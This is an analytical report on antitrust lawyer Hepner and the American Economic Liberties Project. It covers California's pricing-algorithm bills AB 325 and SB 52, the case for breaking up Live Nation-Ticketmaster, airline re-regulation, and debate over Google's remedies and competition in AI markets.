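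The definition of a common pricing algorithm caused a more technical dispute. The June text covered any process that used "the same or substantially similar data" for a similar function. Opponents pointed out that most pricing tools learn from similar data, so two unrelated products might count as a common pricing algorithm. In August, Aguiar-Curry changed the definition to a methodology that uses competitor data and is "used by two or more persons." This largely met the objection, but the final definition is still much wider than the one Enson had wanted, which was limited to competitors using identical algorithms and inputs. It includes tools that use only public data about competitors.

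The sharpest exchange was about coercion. Enson said that it was "not a core antitrust concept" and that he knew of no case in which it had played a part in algorithmic price-fixing. His first claim was weak. The Senate committee's staff cited a 1982 California decision, *Kolling v. Dow Jones*, in which the court accepted that a supplier who coerces its distributors can create an unlawful combination. The staff also listed possible forms of coercion, such as charging a penalty, withholding a benefit or hiding a seller's listings.

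Niello asked for examples of the second claim. Hepner said that in some pending cases plaintiffs alleged that it was harder to reject a recommended price than to accept it. A customer might have to appeal, and the vendor might refuse half or even three-quarters of the appeals. He also imagined an online marketplace that ranked sellers higher if they used its pricing tool. Enson replied that virtually every product he knew let customers choose another price.

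Both men could be right, since customers may be allowed to refuse but find it too troublesome to do so. But Hepner named no defendants, so the senators had no way to check his figures. The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, called the exchange "clear as mud" but voted for the bill. The legislature later amended the text so that the price in question had to be one the common algorithm recommended. The Office of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry (2025) described the change as a response to business concerns.

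### Where AI comes in

Neither AB 325 nor SB 52 was limited to pricing software that uses AI. Aguiar-Curry told the Assembly committee that the tools companies use to collude are "as smart as Open AI or as dumb as Excel". Earlier drafts of AB 325 mentioned machine learning, but the final definition covers "any methodology" and does not mention AI. Using computers to coordinate prices also predates modern AI. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines for using a shared computer system to signal fares to one another, which may have cost passengers more than $1 billion over four years. All eight eventually settled or accepted a court order.

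Supporters nevertheless often presented AB 325 as a response to AI. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry (2025), Catherine Bracy of TechEquity accused grocery companies and "Wall Street landlords" of using AI to squeeze customers. Ash Kalra, who chaired the Assembly committee, said advances in AI let firms coordinate prices without human involvement. At the two Judiciary Committee hearings, Hepner spoke of software, algorithms and platforms but did not mention AI.

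Some AI pricing programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different prices and repeats those that earn a profit. Researchers have warned that rival programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, which a shared spreadsheet cannot do. If each landlord in the example had its own learning program, both might settle on $2,200 with no common vendor and no agreement between people. AB 325 would probably not apply, because it covers only algorithms that two or more persons use and requires a conspiracy or coercion.

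### SB 52 and rents

SB 52, by Senator Sasha Renée Pérez, was simpler and in some ways stronger. The tenants' group ACCE, TechEquity and the Western Center on Law and Poverty sponsored it. Hepner appeared at hearings for the bill on 22 April and 1 July, according to CalMatters.

The April version, which staff analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 52 (Pérez)* (2025), barred vendors from supplying a rent-setting algorithm that they intended two or more landlords in the same or a related market to use. It also barred landlords from using one to set rents if they knew, or should have known, that a competitor did the same. Tenants could sue without proving an agreement. Penalties were up to $1,000 per violation, and each flat counted as a separate violation every month. For the two landlords in the example, penalties could have totalled up to $200,000 a month, close to the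 entire income of one of them.

Pérez cited a White House estimate that rent-setting software cost affected tenants an average of $70 a month. RealPage, the California Apartment Association and the state's realtors opposed the bill. San Francisco had already banned algorithms that set rents using nonpublic competitor data. The original version of SB 52 went further, restricting shared tools regardless of the data they used.

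The Senate passed SB 52, the rental bill, by 28 votes to 9. By July Pérez had narrowed it to algorithms that process nonpublic competitor data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 52 (Pérez)* (2025). The change brought the bill closer to San Francisco's rule, but the bill still did not require proof of a conspiracy or coercion. Two Assembly committees approved it before the Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 52* (2025), and it went no further that year. California was left with a law that covers all industries but requires a conspiracy or coercion.

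### Labor and the next antitrust bill

Hepner's legislative work also covers labor, and he appeared twice on AB 692, the bill about employment contracts. AB 325 applies to workers too, because its definition of "price" includes what a company pays employees and contractors. Employers who conspired through shared software to hold down wages would therefore break the same law as landlords who conspired through it to raise rents.

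In 2026 AELP backed another Aguiar-Curry bill to amend the Cartwright Act, AB 1776. The act applies only to two or more parties acting together, and AB 1776 would extend it to a dominant company that shuts out rivals on its own. The bill's language began as a recommendation from the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that proposes legal reforms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry)* lists AELP among the sponsors and notes that the wording changed after objections, much as AB 325's had.

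## Market power, break-ups and competition in AI

Two of Hepner's publications show how he argues about concentrated industries. In January 2024 he and Katherine Van Dyck called for the break-up of Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. Earlier, probably in early 2023, he and William J. McGee asked the government to take control of air fares and routes but did not propose breaking up any airline. His views on AI companies are much harder to document, and the clearest statements on them come from AELP.

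### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation promotes concerts, runs venues, manages artists and, through Ticketmaster, sells tickets. In 2008 Ticketmaster was still a separate company, with 82.9% of the ticketing market for major concert venues. Live Nation, its largest customer, then started its own ticketing service, and Ticketmaster's share fell to 66.4%. In February 2009 the two companies announced a merger.

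The Justice Department sued, but in 2010 it let the merger go ahead under a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The merged company had to license its ticketing software to a rival, AEG, and sell a ticketing subsidiary. For ten years it also could not retaliate against venues that used another ticket seller.

Van Dyck and Hepner (2024), in *The Case Against Live Nation-Ticketmaster*, argue that the decree failed because Live Nation kept the means and the motive to retaliate. Live Nation controls many of the tours that fill arenas. If an independent arena wants to leave Ticketmaster, Live Nation can send those tours elsewhere, including to the 172 venues it owns, leases or operates. If the arena stays, every ticket it sells earns fees for a company that competes with it for concerts. They argue that artists lose too, because a promoter that also owns the venue has little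 reason to keep the venue's charges down.

In 2019 the Justice Department accused Live Nation of repeatedly breaking the decree. The company paid $3 million and accepted a five-and-a-half-year extension, an outside monitor and a penalty of $1 million for each further act of retaliation. Its 2022 revenue was $16.7 billion, or about $1 million every half hour. Van Dyck and Hepner were surely right that such a penalty would deter very little.

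They asked for four remedies:

1. Split Live Nation into independent companies for ticketing, promotion, venues and artist management.
2. Let any potential competitor obtain a permanent licence to Ticketmaster's core software, for a fee if necessary.
3. Forbid Ticketmaster to sign exclusive contracts with venues.
4. Keep each of the new companies out of the others' businesses.

Separating Ticketmaster from Live Nation might achieve little on its own, because Ticketmaster had used long exclusive contracts to dominate ticketing for two decades before the merger. Its fees had stayed the same even when online sales cut its costs. *Live Nation Breakup* (2024), an article on Truth on the Market, a blog often critical of antitrust intervention, questions whether the merger caused Ticketmaster's problems, and this history gives that doubt some support. But it is also why Van Dyck and Hepner wanted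 to ban the exclusive contracts as well as undo the merger.

They go too far in calling the decree a 13-year experiment that proved conduct rules ineffective against a monopoly. By their own account, the fines were tiny and the monitoring was opaque, so the decree tested only a weak set of rules. The American Antitrust Institute, which had opposed the merger in 2009 and also campaigns for stronger enforcement, called those rules "ineffectual" too. The better argument for a break-up is that an independent promoter would gain nothing by punishing a venue for its choice of ticket seller, so nobody would have to watch for such retaliation.

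Hepner stated the conclusion more bluntly in the American Economic Liberties Project's *The DOJ Can and Should Break Up Live Nation-Ticketmaster Monopoly*: "the obvious remedy is the best remedy: break it up". He and Van Dyck had suggested either asking the court to rewrite the decree or filing a new case under the Sherman Act. In May 2024 the Justice Department filed a new case, and Attorney General Merrick Garland also called for a break-up.

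The paper did not start the government's investigation, which the press had already reported in November 2022. The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) more plausibly added pressure through its Break Up Ticketmaster campaign, which began in October 2022 and generated more than 100,000 letters to the Justice Department. Hepner welcomed the lawsuit in AELP's *DOJ Files Suit to Break Up Live Nation-Ticketmaster*, which identifies him as Senior Legal Counsel. AELP had called him Legal Counsel when it released the paper, so he was probably promoted in early 2024.

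### The case for regulating airlines again

From 1938 to 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines flew which routes and what they charged. In a reply to the Brookings Institution economist Clifford Winston, Hepner and McGee call for a return to "public control of price and route-setting".

Their reason is the way airline costs work. A flight costs nearly as much to run with 100 passengers as with 150, so an airline gains from selling empty seats at almost any fare. When rivals all do this, fares may not cover the cost of the planes. Some airlines then fail or merge, and the survivors can charge more on routes where they have no competitors. Hepner and McGee count more than 200 airlines that had gone bankrupt or been bought by 1990. Four carriers now control 80% of the domestic market, and the industry still needed a $54 billion bailout in the pandemic. Hepner and McGee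 blame "excessive and destructive competition", although antitrust lawyers usually object to too little competition.

In *Airline Competition, Regulatory Policy, and Constructive Policy Improvements*, presented to a Senate committee in February 2023, Winston (2023) argued that airlines compete on individual routes, so a national count of airlines is a poor measure of competition. About 80% of domestic passengers fly on routes with at least one low-cost carrier. He wanted more competition from foreign airlines on domestic routes and from privately owned airports.

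The two sides disagree most about fares. Winston noted that fares after inflation were 60% lower in 2020 than in 1980, but 2020 is a poor year for comparison because the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel. In reply to an earlier article of his, Hepner and McGee wrote that jets and cheaper fuel had made fares fall faster in the decade before deregulation than in the decade after. Neither trend shows what passengers would have paid if regulation had continued.

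Winston and his colleague Steven Morrison had tried to estimate that. They compared the same routes in 1977 and 1983, adjusting for fuel prices and the state of the economy, and found that lower fares and more frequent flights were worth about $6 billion a year to travellers. In a later comparison, which ran into the 1990s, fares were 22% lower than the old regulatory formula would have produced. These comparisons are better evidence than Hepner and McGee's trend, although they are of little use for judging today's more concentrated industry.

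Hepner and McGee also leave out that airlines filled only about 55% of their seats under regulation, against more than 80% now, and that passengers had to pay for the empty ones. Winston objected to regulated fares mainly because he thought a cap would take away the profits airlines need to survive bad years. Hepner and McGee answer that they want reasonable fares, not the lowest possible ones. But a rule that prevents price wars must sometimes keep fares up, so some travellers would pay more.

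Their case is stronger for small cities. Winston could point to former hubs such as Cincinnati, where low-cost airlines moved in after Delta cut flights, but no airline has to serve a town where it loses money. A regulator that assigns routes can require the service, as long as passengers elsewhere or taxpayers cover the loss.

Hepner favours a structural remedy for the concert industry and regulation for airlines, which is less contradictory than it looks. Live Nation's power comes partly from owning businesses whose interests conflict, and separating them would remove the conflict. Splitting a large airline in two would leave both halves with the same fixed costs and the same incentive to cut fares. This difference would explain his choice of remedies, though he has not set it out as a general rule. AB 325, the law on pricing algorithms that he supported in Sacramento, also regulates conduct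 and does not change ownership.

### AELP on Google and generative AI

Hepner does not seem to have published a detailed position on competition among AI companies. His closest idea, from 2019, was to use San Francisco's permits to discourage companies from buying startups for their data, but it dealt with businesses such as scooter rental. AELP has taken clear positions on Google's place in AI, but it does not name Hepner in its 2025 statement or in the published summary of its 2026 brief. The views below are therefore attributed to AELP, though he may have contributed to either document.

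Both documents concern the remedy in the government's search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, if that proved insufficient, perhaps its Android operating system. He rejected both proposals on 2 September 2025 and imposed rules on Google's conduct instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google can still pay for default placement, but it may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine or Gemini AI app. It must also share some search data with rivals and supply them with search results.

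The Justice Department presented the ruling as a success and stressed that the remedies would reach generative AI. The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) disagreed the same day. In *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta's Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025), AELP's executive director, Nidhi Hegde, said that Mehta had left Google's power "almost fully intact". AELP objected that Google could still use Android, YouTube and Gemini to favour its own services, and urged the government to appeal.

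By the time the case reached the appeals court, AELP had made AI central to its argument. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026), dated 4 August, attacks Mehta's reason for caution. He had seen AI as a threat to Google's search monopoly and hoped that investment in AI would help rivals compete for default placement. AELP argued that Google was instead extending its advantage into AI. Default placement brings Google more searches and more revenue. The revenue pays for further placement, and the search index supplies information for its AI products' answers. A rival with an equally good model may have neither the placement nor the index.

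AELP relied on Supreme Court decisions under which courts in doubt about a remedy should decide against the company that broke the law. It wanted the case sent back with an order to ban the default payments and to reconsider the sale of Chrome. It was mostly seeking conduct rules, with a structural remedy left as a possibility.

Google took the opposite view of AI. In *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*, Mulholland (2025) wrote for the company that AI gives people "so many more ways to find information" and that competition is intense. AELP answered that Google was rapidly gaining share in AI markets. But a company with a better product would gain share too, so AELP's case depends on showing that the payments and the search index produced those gains.

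### Whether AI markets need antitrust action

Some critics think antitrust authorities have turned to AI too early. The title of Barnett (2026), *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, refers to a film about police who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett argues that regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom opened investigations and considered preventive measures "even before any significant harm to competition can be identified". Meanwhile, thousands of startups had entered the market.

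Barnett argued in 2024 that capable newcomers could generally get the inputs they needed, and Truth on the Market (2024) quoted this view approvingly. The same article warned that official suspicion could discourage deals between large platforms and small AI developers. Such deals can help a small company survive, so blocking them as a precaution could reduce competition.

This objection is weaker against AELP's position on Google, because a court has already found that Google broke the law. A judge designing a remedy for an old monopoly can reasonably ask whether its profits are financing a new one. Barnett's argument is stronger against measures aimed at AI companies that no court has found liable.

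Goldstein and Salib (2026) challenge the assumption that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They point out that matching the best model six months later is cheap, so the enormous cost of training the best model may not limit competition to one or two companies. Their example is DeepSeek v3, a Chinese company's model that came out after OpenAI's GPT-4o and matched it.

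They also reject the idea that the leader's advantage must grow because more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. They argue that recent advances in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, have made user data much less important. If they are right, Hepner's 2019 concern about companies accumulating data applies less to AI models than to the apps he was discussing. The comparison with airlines is also weaker, since a follower that can copy cheaply does not have to recover the leader's costs.

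Their argument is persuasive about building models, but it doesn't resolve AELP's concern about reaching customers. A company may match Google's model six months later and still have no way to become the default on a phone. Search data may also help an AI product look things up, even if its model no longer needs that data for training.

The Trump administration has also been sceptical of intervention. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem "right now". According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he counted at least five frontier laboratories and said their models overtook one another every week.

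Supporters of antitrust action reply that AI laboratories are less independent than their number suggests. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026), Berkeley law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy asks whether the leading AI companies will remain independent or come to rely on technology giants for money and computing power. He observes in Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* that the companies able to finance AI on this scale already dominate technology markets. Microsoft alone has put roughly $13 billion into OpenAI.

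Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* describes how Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI laboratories, which then spend heavily on the investors' cloud services. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. That gain is good evidence of financial ties but not of Amazon's market power. Such investments can also create competition, as when Microsoft financed a challenger to Google.

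Supporters of intervention also differ over the remedy. *AI Neutrality* (2026) draws on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and discusses Anthropic's restrictions on outside software that used its Claude models. A neutrality rule would leave ownership unchanged and depend on enforcement, which is where the Live Nation decree failed.

Van Dyck and Hepner's reasoning about Live Nation might favour separating cloud services from AI development, because a cloud company that sells its own models competes with the AI laboratories it supplies. But their case rested on a history of threats against venues. The case for a break-up in AI would need comparable evidence that cloud companies were using their position to hold back the laboratories that depend on them.
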